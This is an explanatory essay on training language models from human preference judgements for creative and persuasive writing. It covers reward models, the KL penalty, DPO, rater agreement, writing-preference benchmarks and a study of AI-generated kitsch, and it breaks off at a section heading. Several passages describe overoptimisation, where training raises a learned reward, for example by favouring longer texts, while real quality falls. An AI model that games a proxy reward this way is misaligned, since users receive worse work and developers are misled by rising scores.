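# Can AI systems be reliably trained on human preferences for creative and persuasive quality?

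## How a preference becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down a rule for good output. People compare outputs, a statistical model learns to predict which ones they will pick, and developers then adjust the AI system until it produces more of what the model predicts they will pick. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and other developers of large chatbots have since used the method widely. Creative and persuasive writing has no answer key, so people's choices are most of the evidence of quality that a developer has, and it is not obvious that they are good enough evidence to rely on so heavily.

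For example, someone asks a language model to begin a story about a ferry pilot's last crossing before a bridge opens, and the model writes two opening sentences for comparison.

- Opening A: "The river had kept Ruth's secrets for thirty years, and tonight it seemed ready to give them back."
- Opening B: "The ferry company's letter ran to two lines, so Ruth read it twice and then wedged it under the short leg of the table."

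A preference judgement is a person's choice between two outputs, or rating of one, which developers treat as evidence of quality. For example, a paid rater might read two outputs and click on the one she prefers. That click carries very little information, because she gives no reason and the strength of her preference is usually lost. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026) describes an early project that let raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale but reduced each answer to "A" or "B" before training. Meta's Llama 2, in 2023, was an exception. Its developers trained the scoring model to leave a wider gap between two outputs' scores when raters had felt more strongly.

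### From a click to a score

To learn from thousands of such clicks, developers need a rule that connects choices to quantities. Most of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every output a hidden score, its reward $r$, and makes the chance that A beats B the logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

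If A and B have equal rewards, A should win 50% of its comparisons with B. If A's reward is higher by 0.4, then $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67, and A should win 1/(1 + 0.67) of them, or about 60%. If A's reward is higher by 2, it should win about 88%.

Nobody can observe the rewards, so developers estimate them. They take a language model, attach a small output layer that yields a single number, the reward $r$, and train it on the recorded choices to predict which output people will prefer. This is called a reward model. For each pair, training reduces the penalty $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. Suppose the reward model scores A 0.4 higher than B. A rater who picks A adds a penalty of 0.51, with a gradient of size 0.40 that widens the gap. A rater who picks B adds a penalty of 0.91, with a gradient of size 0.60 that narrows it. If 60 of 100 raters pick A and 40 pick B,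 the gradients cancel (60 × 0.40 = 40 × 0.60) and the gap stays the same.

The formula gives the same 0.4 for very different groups of readers. All 100 readers might lean slightly towards A, each picking B four times out of ten. Or 60 might love lyrical openings and always pick A, while the other 40 hate them and always pick B.

Rewards are also purely relative. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, so a high score means only that an opening would probably beat the alternatives, which may all have been poor. And because each output gets one number, the formula ranks all outputs on a single scale. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads a third opening by 0.4, the formula predicts that A will beat the third 69% of the time, whatever actual readers prefer. Lambert considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well, but lists intransitive choices among the ways real preferences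 depart from the theory.

### From a score to a changed model

The usual next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a batch of openings, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring openings become likelier. Without a brake, this can end in repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model's starting distribution of outputs. They look for the distribution $\pi$ that achieves

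$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence from the starting model.

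This problem has an exact solution. Divide the objective by $\beta$ and gather the terms, and it becomes a constant minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution. A KL divergence cannot go below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best $\pi$ is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

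The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies each output's original probability under the model by the exponential of the output's reward divided by $\beta$.

Suppose the starting model in the ferry pilot example was equally likely to write A or B. With $\beta = 1$, the gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.4}$, about 1.5, so when the trained model writes one of the two, it writes A 60% of the time, the same share of raters who preferred it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{4}$, about 55, and A's share rises to 98%. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but the lower $\beta$ penalises drift from the starting model less, so a mild preference among raters becomes a near-total one in the model's output. These figures describe the optimum of the training objective, which real training runs only approach.

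*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same solution to creative writing, where many possible outputs are about equally good. Raters' choices among those outputs therefore depend on factors other than quality, including typicality bias, the tendency to prefer the more conventional of two equally good outputs.

Best-of-n selection saves the cost of further training by leaving the language model unchanged. The model writes $n$ openings, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With $n = 16$, that opening sits, on average, at about the 94th percentile of what the model would have written, as ranked by the reward model. Developers can also train the language model on the highest-scoring outputs, which is called rejection sampling; Lambert reports successful versions with ten to thirty or more candidates per prompt. Best-of-n changes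 the distribution of outputs much less than reinforcement learning does. It can only select what the original model could already write, which limits both the possible harm and the possible gain.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without a separate reward model. Its inventors turned the exact solution round. If the best distribution multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then the reward must equal $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt that term cancels. The Bradley–Terry formula can then take its rewards straight from the language model's own probabilities. Let $s_A = \log\big(\pi(A)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\big)$ be the amount by which training has so far raised the log-probability of opening A, and $s_B$ the same for opening B. When the rater picks A,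 the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

The click on A thus raises A's probability relative to B's, measured from their starting values. Lambert points out that both probabilities can fall, as long as B's falls further, and researchers do not fully understand which other outputs become more likely. In the comparisons Lambert reviews, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but many developers accept this because DPO is simpler. DPO makes the same assumptions about raters as the reward model did.

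The sequence of example answers, reward model and reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose reward model drew on 33,000 prompts. Training pipelines have since grown considerably longer. For Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe of late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI trained on about a million preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning on about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. By 2026 the developers of several leading open models were training separate specialists and then distilling them into one model. These longer pipelines still include a preference training stage, which Lambert describes as largely about style. A second textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also proceeds from Bradley–Terry rewards through the KL penalty to DPO, and includes a section on disagreement between annotators.

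Increasingly, the rater is another AI model. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human judgement costs a dollar or more and an AI judgement less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but more biased. The large laboratories still buy human judgements and regard them as a competitive advantage. A developer who uses an AI judge also still needs some human standard of taste to tell whether the judge is any good.

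### Stories, appeals and proofs

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on reward models for storytelling, notes that mathematics and coding provide automatic feedback, while stories have no correct answer to base a reward on.

A proof checker gives the same verdict no matter who runs it or how many similar proofs it has already checked. It tests for what the developer wants, a valid proof. Even a model trained hard to pass the checker has to produce valid proofs, unless the checker has a bug. Running code against tests comes close to this, though bad code will pass if the tests are too thin.

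A rater choosing between two stories has no right answer to find, as there would be for a question about who is president. Lambert illustrates this by asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. The usual response is to ask raters to compare texts instead of scoring them. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models for creative writing, explains that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, while people find it more natural to choose between two texts. Comparisons avoid the problem of raters using the scale differently, but they don't ensure that the chosen text is the better one.

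A donation appeal falls between a story and a proof in how easily its quality can be checked. Which of two letters raises more money is a matter of fact, but a rater choosing between them is only predicting the answer, or perhaps just reporting which one she liked. Someone has to send both letters to find out.

Even predicting people's choices is hard when the texts are stories. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the preferred story from each of 1,133 sets of four, with every set written to a single premise. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o used as a judge, scored 66.3%, and several purpose-built reward models did worse than guessing, one of them at 14.9%. Existing reward models also tended to favour AI-written stories over human ones, which makes them poorly suited to training a model towards human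 writing. The team's own reward model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, reached 75.0%, and when they used it for best-of-n selection, it generally chose stories closer to human preferences than other reward models did.

The team tested judges from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better than those figures suggest. The "preferred" story in a set was often chosen by a vote among four AI models, which people then verified. Many of the training pairs also relied on popularity or authorship, which may go with quality but don't record a reader's choice between two texts. For about 6,000 pairs, the winner was the story with more readers on the Chinese site Douban. For about 30,000, the team assumed that a human original was better than an AI rewrite, and checked that assumption on 20 samples.

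### Four conditions

A preference signal must meet four conditions before a developer can rely on optimising it: agreement, validity, stability and robustness. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

*Agreement* means most of the intended readers, shown the same pair, make the same choice, so one ranking can stand for all of them. It fails when readers who love lyrical prose pick A and readers who love dry prose pick B. Each group may be choosing well for itself, and its preference may last, but a single score can match only one group's ranking.

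*Validity* means that the output readers prefer is the better one by the standard the work has to meet, such as literary merit or money raised. Raters' preferences would lack validity if every rater chose the same ornate charity letter each time they were asked, but a plainer letter brought in more donations.

A signal has *stability* if first-exposure liking predicts long-run approval. First-exposure liking is how much someone likes an output or style when judging it once, with little previous exposure to that style. Long-run approval is how much they like the style after meeting it repeatedly. Everyone might like Opening A at first, with good reason, but tire of its style by the fiftieth story in which a river keeps secrets. As Lambert notes, the theory behind reinforcement learning assumes that a reward is a fixed function of what the system does, whereas people's preferences drift with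 experience, possibly even during a long labelling session.

*Robustness* means that a higher score still indicates that readers would prefer the output as training changes what the model writes, even for outputs unlike any the raters saw. Suppose readers agree, judge well and never tire, but longer openings usually won in the training pairs. The reward model learns to give longer openings higher scores, and training eventually produces four-page openings that nobody would choose. This risk is one reason developers collect fresh judgements on the current model's outputs, often in weekly batches.

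All four conditions can hold to varying degrees, and they must hold more closely the more strongly the developer optimizes for the reward. An error of 0.4 in the reward, whatever its source, multiplies the odds between two outputs by 1.5 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 55 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A signal good enough for choosing the best of four drafts may be unfit for a long run of reinforcement learning.

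The argument for training on taste depends on four conditions. Training raises the score. If the signal is robust, raters like those who supplied the data would prefer the new outputs. If readers agree, the intended readers at large would prefer them too. If the signal is also valid, the new outputs are better, and if it is stable, readers will still approve once the style is everywhere. Under these conditions, optimising the signal improves the work. The sceptic accepts the mathematics but denies one or more of the conditions. Denying one is enough to defeat the argument, although this does not prove that the work gets worse. A sceptic may also deny a condition only for some kinds of writing, since readers might agree about two-line product descriptions but disagree about poems.

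A preference signal *can be optimised* if training makes the score rise. Preferences for writing will generally meet this condition, since reinforcement learning is very good at raising whatever number it is given. A signal *can be reliably optimised* if the quality of the work also rises and stays up, both as training continues and as readers grow used to the results. Overoptimisation occurs when developers push so far towards a measured reward that the quality it stood for falls. Developers can watch the score on a graph during training, but to find out about the quality, someone has to show the work to readers who had no part in the training and go back to them later.

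## How far readers agree about good writing

Suppose two raters read the openings about the ferry pilot, and one picks A while the other picks B. One of them may have clicked without reading properly. One may be inconsistent, picking A today when she would have picked B last week in a different mood. Or the two may have different tastes, and each would make the same choice whenever asked.

Telling these causes apart requires showing the same pair to the same readers more than once. Careless readers will contradict themselves within the hour, and inconsistent ones after a few days or weeks. Readers with different tastes will repeat their own choices but continue to disagree with each other. The agreement figures below come from comparing different readers, so they reflect the combined effects of all three causes.

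### Correcting for chance

Two raters who toss coins will agree on about half of all pairs, so a raw percentage of agreement looks better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of openings:

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

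They agree on 75 pairs. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A in 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of pairs and both would pick B in 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5%, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.50$$

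A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate". Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha also uses 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and on a rating scale it can treat ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

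Kappa also depends on how lopsided the choices are. If each rater picked A in 90 of the 100 pairs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and an observed agreement of 86% would give a kappa of only 0.22.

### Typical figures

In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three expert annotators compared stories from a newly trained model with stories from a small baseline model. Any two annotators agreed on 77% to 85% of the comparisons, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.548. In *RAVEL* (2026), two writing experts scoring the same model-written text agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.71. Agreement was much lower in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), where three volunteers rated 100 stories from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.232 for craft, 0.201 for structure and 0.036 for originality, the last hardly more than chance would predict.

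Agreement also varies with subject matter. The largest of these samples, from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), consists of research reports rather than fiction. Three experts judged each of its 5,651 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.428). Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348).

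The team that built that dataset treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on its labels. That seems too low, because 71.4% is how often one expert matches another. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, and on the rest two outvoted one. A model that always picked the majority's choice would therefore match about 86% of the individual votes, so a reward model can still learn a good deal when experts agree only moderately.

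These figures may overstate agreement on the comparisons that developers train on. Readers agree easily when one text is plainly worse, as a small baseline model's story often will be. Late in training, developers compare outputs from a single model that no longer has obvious faults, and readers probably agree less about those pairs. Agreement also depends on the texts in other ways. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) found, in a small test of Spanish microfiction, that literary experts agreed more about two pieces by an expert author than about pieces by an emerging one.

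### Judging texts without obvious faults

Agreement among readers helps a developer only if a reward model can learn what the readers agree on. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test this on pairs of texts without obvious errors. The benchmark contains 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across 51 kinds of writing from poems to marketing emails.

The team had 20 language models write five answers to each prompt. An automatic filter then discarded about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The team kept a pair of answers only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one, the answers' scores differed by at least one point,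 and their lengths were not too far apart.

They then tested three kinds of model. Sequence classifiers are the ordinary reward models described earlier, which output a single number. Generative reward models write out their reasoning before they choose. Zero-shot judges are general-purpose language models asked to pick the better of two texts, with no special training for the task. Random guessing would score 50%.

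| Kind of model | Number tested | Mean accuracy | Range across models and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classifiers | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | about 65% | 50.3% to 81.8% |
| Zero-shot judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |

Reward models score about 95% on the objective tasks in RewardBench, a standard test that covers safety, factual errors and following instructions. The team compares this with the 52.7% here, 42 percentage points lower, and concludes that current methods mostly teach reward models to detect errors.

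The matching supports part of this conclusion. Since both texts in a pair are grammatical and factually sound, a reward model cannot score well by spotting mistakes, and most of the sequence classifiers had few other ways to judge the texts. The annotators saw a difference that these models missed. But the 42-point difference is between two tests that also used different prompts, tasks and annotators. To measure the effect of removing errors, researchers would have to test the same pairs with and without them.

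The texts are also only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. Some of what looks like taste could therefore be a preference for longer texts.

The benchmark also can't show how often readers agree, because the team discarded pairs on which annotators split or saw little difference. The annotators had also practised on 50 shared examples and discussed their disagreements, which would have brought their standards closer together. The reward models' low scores look worse as a result, because the models failed on pairs that trained readers found fairly clear. But the benchmark provides little evidence of how untrained readers would judge the discarded pairs.

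The 81.8% that the paper's abstract reports for generative reward models as a group is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%, no better than the best sequence classifier did in English. The 81.8% is itself in doubt, because another team's paper, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), lists RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B at 59.8% on this benchmark. Yet its figures for several other models match the English results exactly. The best model in that comparison, which writes a list of criteria before judging, reached 63.2%.

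The order was reversed on the writing tasks in *RMGAP* (2026), a different test of reward models, where a model that outputs a single number scored 67.7% and one that generates its verdict as text scored 62.4%. Reasoning before giving a verdict may help models judge matters of taste, but these results don't establish that it does.

*Beyond Correctness* also reports large swings between genres. One sequence classifier scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%. But nearly all the Chinese poetry accuracies are multiples of one eleventh, so the two models probably got 2 and 9 pairs right out of 11. With so few pairs, luck could explain much of the gap.

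Zero-shot judges have not improved much since. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 53%, Kimi-K2.6 56% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58%. The best result, 64%, came from Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model. Many verdicts also depended on which text came first. Swapping the order changed GPT-5.2's verdict on 46% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on 62%, but Kimi-K2.6's on only 11%. Models released later in 2026 may do better.

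AI judges also match human readers less closely on some qualities than on others. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared seven models' scores with the average scores of five human readers on 200 short Persian literary texts. The correlation averaged about 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness. Giving the models examples, letting them vote or having them debate did not consistently improve the results.

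### Critics and other readers

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for patterns in readers' disagreements to test whether they were more than noise. They used five existing datasets, with a total of 101 readers and 1,471 stories by humans and AI models. The readers were business students and online crowdworkers in two of the datasets, literary professionals such as critics and writers in two others, and creative writing students in the fifth.

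The researchers measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, ease of reading, variety of vocabulary, variation in emotional tone, range of themes and how predictable the text is to a language model. For each reader, they then trained a separate model on pairs of stories that the reader had scored differently, to predict from the differences in features which story the reader had scored higher. They sorted the readers into two clusters based on how much each feature contributed to the predictions of each reader's model.

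The sorting procedure did not use information about anyone's expertise, yet one cluster consisted mainly of lay readers and the other mainly of critics and writers. Readers in the lay cluster cared most about sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while those in the expert cluster cared most about the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. The creative writing students were split between the two clusters.

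The groups also differed in how often they preferred AI writing. The business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons with a human-written one, the creative writing students in 23%, and the two groups of literary professionals in 13% and 2%.

The critics and lay readers read different texts, so those percentages don't show that they would disagree about the same story. The business students compared film synopses by ordinary human writers with ones by a small language model. One group of critics compared GPT-4's writing with that of the novelist Patricio Pron, and the other compared AI models' writing with stories from *The New Yorker*. The clusters may partly reflect these differences in what they read. Having all readers judge the same texts, as researchers later did with imitations of 50 authors, would show whether critics and lay readers disagree.

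The ten creative writing students offer some evidence that the clusters reflect differences between readers, because they all judged stories written to the same prompt and still fell into different clusters. But each student read only 13 stories, which is very few to judge someone's taste by.

Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Their data support that view but don't prove it, and the features they measured omit much of what critics discuss, such as allusions to other works. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by careless clicking alone.

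### The same win rate from different readers

A standard reward model does not distinguish between kinds of readers. As in the earlier example of 100 raters, a 60% win rate for Opening A can come from nearly indifferent readers who each pick it six times out of ten, or from a group in which 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B.

| | All readers nearly indifferent | Readers split 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
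| A's win rate | 60% | 60% |
| Gap in reward between A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| How often two readers agree | 52% | 52% |
| How often a reader repeats her own choice | 52% | 100% |
| A's share after training with β = 0.1 | 98% | 98% |
| Readers who strongly prefer the other opening | none | 40% |

The first three rows show everything a developer can learn about this pair by asking each reader once. They are identical in both columns, so the developer can tell the two cases apart only by asking the same reader again. Agreement between readers is 52% in both columns because two readers both pick A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and both pick B with probability 0.4 × 0.4.

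Training then treats both groups alike. The nearly indifferent readers lose almost nothing when the model writes A 98% of the time. In the split group, 40% of readers almost always get the opening they dislike, even though the model could have given each reader the one they like.

A single score can even favour the output that readers value less on average. Suppose 70% of readers slightly prefer A, with a personal reward gap of 1, so each of them picks it 73% of the time. The other 30% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 4, and pick it 98% of the time. A wins about 52% of comparisons, so training favours it, but the average gap favours B (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5). This average assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be measured against another's, which some might dispute. A developer who counts votes also makes a choice about how to weigh people's feelings, because vote counting gives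 a slight preference nearly as much weight as a strong one.

The prompt sometimes reveals a reader's taste. The reward model scores each output together with its prompt, so it can learn to favour the plainer output when someone has requested plain prose. A request for just a story about a ferry pilot doesn't indicate which style the person prefers. Developers can also train on individual users' tastes or on written rubrics, but both methods replace choices pooled across readers with a different training signal.

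### What more raters can fix

One objection is that disagreement between individuals doesn't matter because developers average over many of them, and the study by Singh and colleagues shows that averaging can work. Volunteers rated stories by models that had received all their instructions at once and by models that had received them piece by piece. The volunteers agreed poorly about individual stories, but their average ratings for structure were 0.53 points higher when the instructions had come all at once (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.74).

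Averaging works here because careless errors and passing moods push ratings up about as often as down, so they tend to cancel. If A's true win rate is 60%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points with 10 independent votes and about 3 with 1,000. When readers are nearly indifferent, a large sample solves the problem, because the developer can find their slight lean towards A and nobody loses much if the developer follows it.

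If readers have settled tastes and 40% of them prefer B, collecting 1,000 votes only measures that share more precisely. Their choices reflect taste rather than error, so there is no single right answer for the average to approach. The result also depends on who votes. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, which the team combines with reactions to single messages to produce one Bradley–Terry ranking. With so many votes, chance errors should be small, but the team warns that the ranking still reflects who chooses to take part and what they ask about. Schools and universities use the site heavily.

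Likewise, if the readers who love opening A fell from 60% of the voters to 45%, opening B would win, and the model would be trained to give B to everyone, even though no reader had changed her mind.

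## Whether being liked is the same as being good

If every rater picked opening A, where the river has kept Ruth's secrets, the developer would no longer have to choose between groups of readers. But the developer still wouldn't know whether A is the better opening, because the raters' choices might show only that they liked it.

A rater may like A at first reading because the image is pretty and easy to follow. If someone asks her for a considered judgement an hour later, she may notice that a river keeping secrets could appear in almost any story, and decide that the letter under the table leg tells her more about Ruth. Neither reaction settles whether A has lasting value, meaning that people will still want to read it in fifty years. Her approval may also depend partly on the author. She may like A more if she hears that a retired ferry pilot wrote it, and less if she hears that a language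 model did.

Paid raters who spend a few minutes comparing two texts mostly pick the one they like more on first reading, though some considered judgement also goes into the choice. Training on their choices improves the writing only if the texts they like also tend to be better at what the writing is meant to achieve. Philosophers disagree about whether quality is anything more than being liked.

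### Practised critics or the whole audience

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) that some judgments of art are better than others, despite the common view that taste cannot be disputed because a feeling cannot be false. He thought nobody would take seriously a reader who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton. Hume kept feeling as the test of art, but his standard was what good critics jointly approve. Such critics have good sense and fine perception, have practised on the kind of art in question, have compared many works, and have put aside their prejudices.

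Hume makes his best argument with a story adapted from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one complains of a hint of leather and the other of a hint of iron, and the company laughs at them. Then someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. So taste can involve skill at noticing what is really there, and other people can sometimes check it. Similarly, a reader who has read about dozens of secretive rivers notices something true about opening A that a newcomer misses.

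The usual objection is that Hume's account is circular, because we seem to need to know which works are good before we can tell which critics are. The key found in the wine barrel only partly answers this. It proves that the two men could detect leather and iron, but it doesn't settle how much a hint of leather should count against a wine. One of Hume's own examples also shows how a practised critic can go wrong. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby with Milton, and later readers have mostly sided with Bunyan. A joint verdict also requires critics to agree, and the experts who judged research reports agreed least about the arts.

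Jeremy Bentham, writing after Hume, took the opposite view that push-pin, a children's game, is more valuable than poetry if it gives more pleasure. The poet Dorothea Lasky came close to this position after readers in an experiment preferred AI-generated poems to human ones, including Lasky's own. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* quotes Lasky as calling it "beautiful" that people had a good experience with a poem, whoever wrote it. The best argument for this view is that a reader's enjoyment needs no further justification, and a critic who thinks the reader should have enjoyed something else needs to give a reason. Much of what people request from chatbots, such as a bedtime story or a birthday verse, is meant mainly to please someone. Hume, too, thought that critics should judge a work by its purpose, which for oratory is to persuade and for poetry is to please.

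But readers don't treat enjoyment and quality as the same thing. They can admire a novel without enjoying it, or enjoy a thriller they wouldn't defend as good. Bentham's view also leaves open when to measure enjoyment. A click counts the same whether a story pleases someone for three minutes or thirty years. So a developer who follows Bentham has to go back to the same readers later, while one who follows Hume has to find more practised readers.

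### Readers who enjoy what they call kitsch

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, tested whether readers could enjoy a story and still find a recognised artistic fault in it. Kitsch is work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. They used three criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka: kitsch depicts subjects that trigger stock emotions, such as love or nostalgia; it presents those subjects in a competent, conventional form, so that anyone can recognise them at once; and it adds nothing to what people already associate with them. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet reminds its owner of a happy week in Paris, but she learns nothing about the tower from it.

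The team chose ten stories of about 500 words from the winners of a flash fiction competition, making sure some were kitschier than others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reduced each story to a one-sentence premise and then wrote a new story from the premise alone. Participants did not know where either story came from.

In a pilot study, 60 people cast 485 votes on which story in a pair was kitschier. The AI story got 50.7% of the votes overall, but votes varied with what participants meant by "kitsch". The researchers had asked for their definitions, which fell into four main groups. People who meant sentimental or easily accessible writing usually picked the AI story, and people who meant bad or quirky writing usually picked the human one.

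For the main study, 101 new participants first chose one of the four definitions, then said which story in each pair was kitschier and which they had enjoyed more. In 505 votes, they found the AI story kitschier 59.5% of the time. The last two columns of the table give the estimated chance that a participant enjoyed the AI story more, depending on which story they had found kitschier.

| Chosen meaning of "kitsch" | Participants | Found AI story kitschier | Enjoyed AI story more, if human story seemed kitschier | Enjoyed AI story more, if AI story seemed kitschier |
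|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Overall, participants enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of judgements (95% confidence interval 62.6% to 71.0%). This interval is probably too narrow, because each person made about five judgements and all the judgements concerned the same ten pairs. The figure was between about 60% and 72% in all four groups.

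About half the participants chose one of the first two definitions, which match Kulka's criteria. Their answers are the evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The other half mostly found the human stories kitschier. When people who defined kitsch as bad art called a story kitsch, they were close to saying they disliked it, which explains the drop from 90.7% to 28.6%.

The answers from the 35 people in the first row matter most for validity. Their definition covered sentimental and emotionally manipulative writing, which most people would consider faults. When they found more of this in the AI story, they still enjoyed it more 63.8% of the time. A developer who recorded only their enjoyment would have missed the complaint. Klinge and colleagues therefore warn researchers not to measure artistic value just by asking which version people like better.

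Nobody in the experiment rated literary merit, so the result does not prove that the human stories were better. The competition's jury had liked the human stories, but it never saw the AI ones. Calling the kitschier stories worse assumes that stock emotion and conventional form lower a story's value, which someone who shares Bentham's view would not accept.

The way the team generated the stories may also have made the AI versions more sentimental. In one of the original stories, a man drinks on a park bench and is later seen screaming a child's name in a playground. GPT-4o's premise for it begins "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss". The premise names the emotions and leaves out the bench and the playground, so the model started from stock emotions, without the details that made the original distinctive. Giving the same premises to human writers would show how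 much of the kitsch came from the premises.

### Whether preference training is the cause

Klinge and colleagues call kitsch an almost necessary result of how developers train language models, and give three reasons. A model trained to predict the next word learns to favour frequent continuations, and so conventional phrasing and common themes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they describe as an engine for mass appeal, then rewards whatever people like. Finally, they argue that a model has no inner life and so no artistic intention to express.

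Only the second reason concerns preferences. The first would also apply to a base model, which has had no preference training, and the third would apply however the model was trained. GPT-4o had been through both pretraining and preference training, and the experiment varied neither, so it cannot show which made the stories kitschy. To find out, researchers would have to give the same premises to one model before and after preference training.

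Preference training could still plausibly produce kitsch if raters lean towards sentimental stories and a developer optimises for their choices. If raters preferred the sentimental story 67% of the time, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply its odds by more than a thousand. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are easy to take in, which would lead raters to favour sentimental stories.

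Similar features appear in other models' fiction. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes how researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind analyzed more than 50,000 AI-generated stories. The AI stories over-explained their themes and kept to tidy, single-track plots, while human authors made their protagonists' choices more morally ambiguous. These findings make it less likely that the kitsch is peculiar to GPT-4o, but its cause is still unclear because all these models learned both to predict text and to please people.

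"Almost necessary" is too strong. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) reports that expert readers often preferred AI writing to human writing once researchers had trained the model on real authors' books, though they had not liked what models wrote from a prompt alone. If changing the training data can win over experts, kitsch is probably not inherent to language models.

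### Famous poets against ChatGPT

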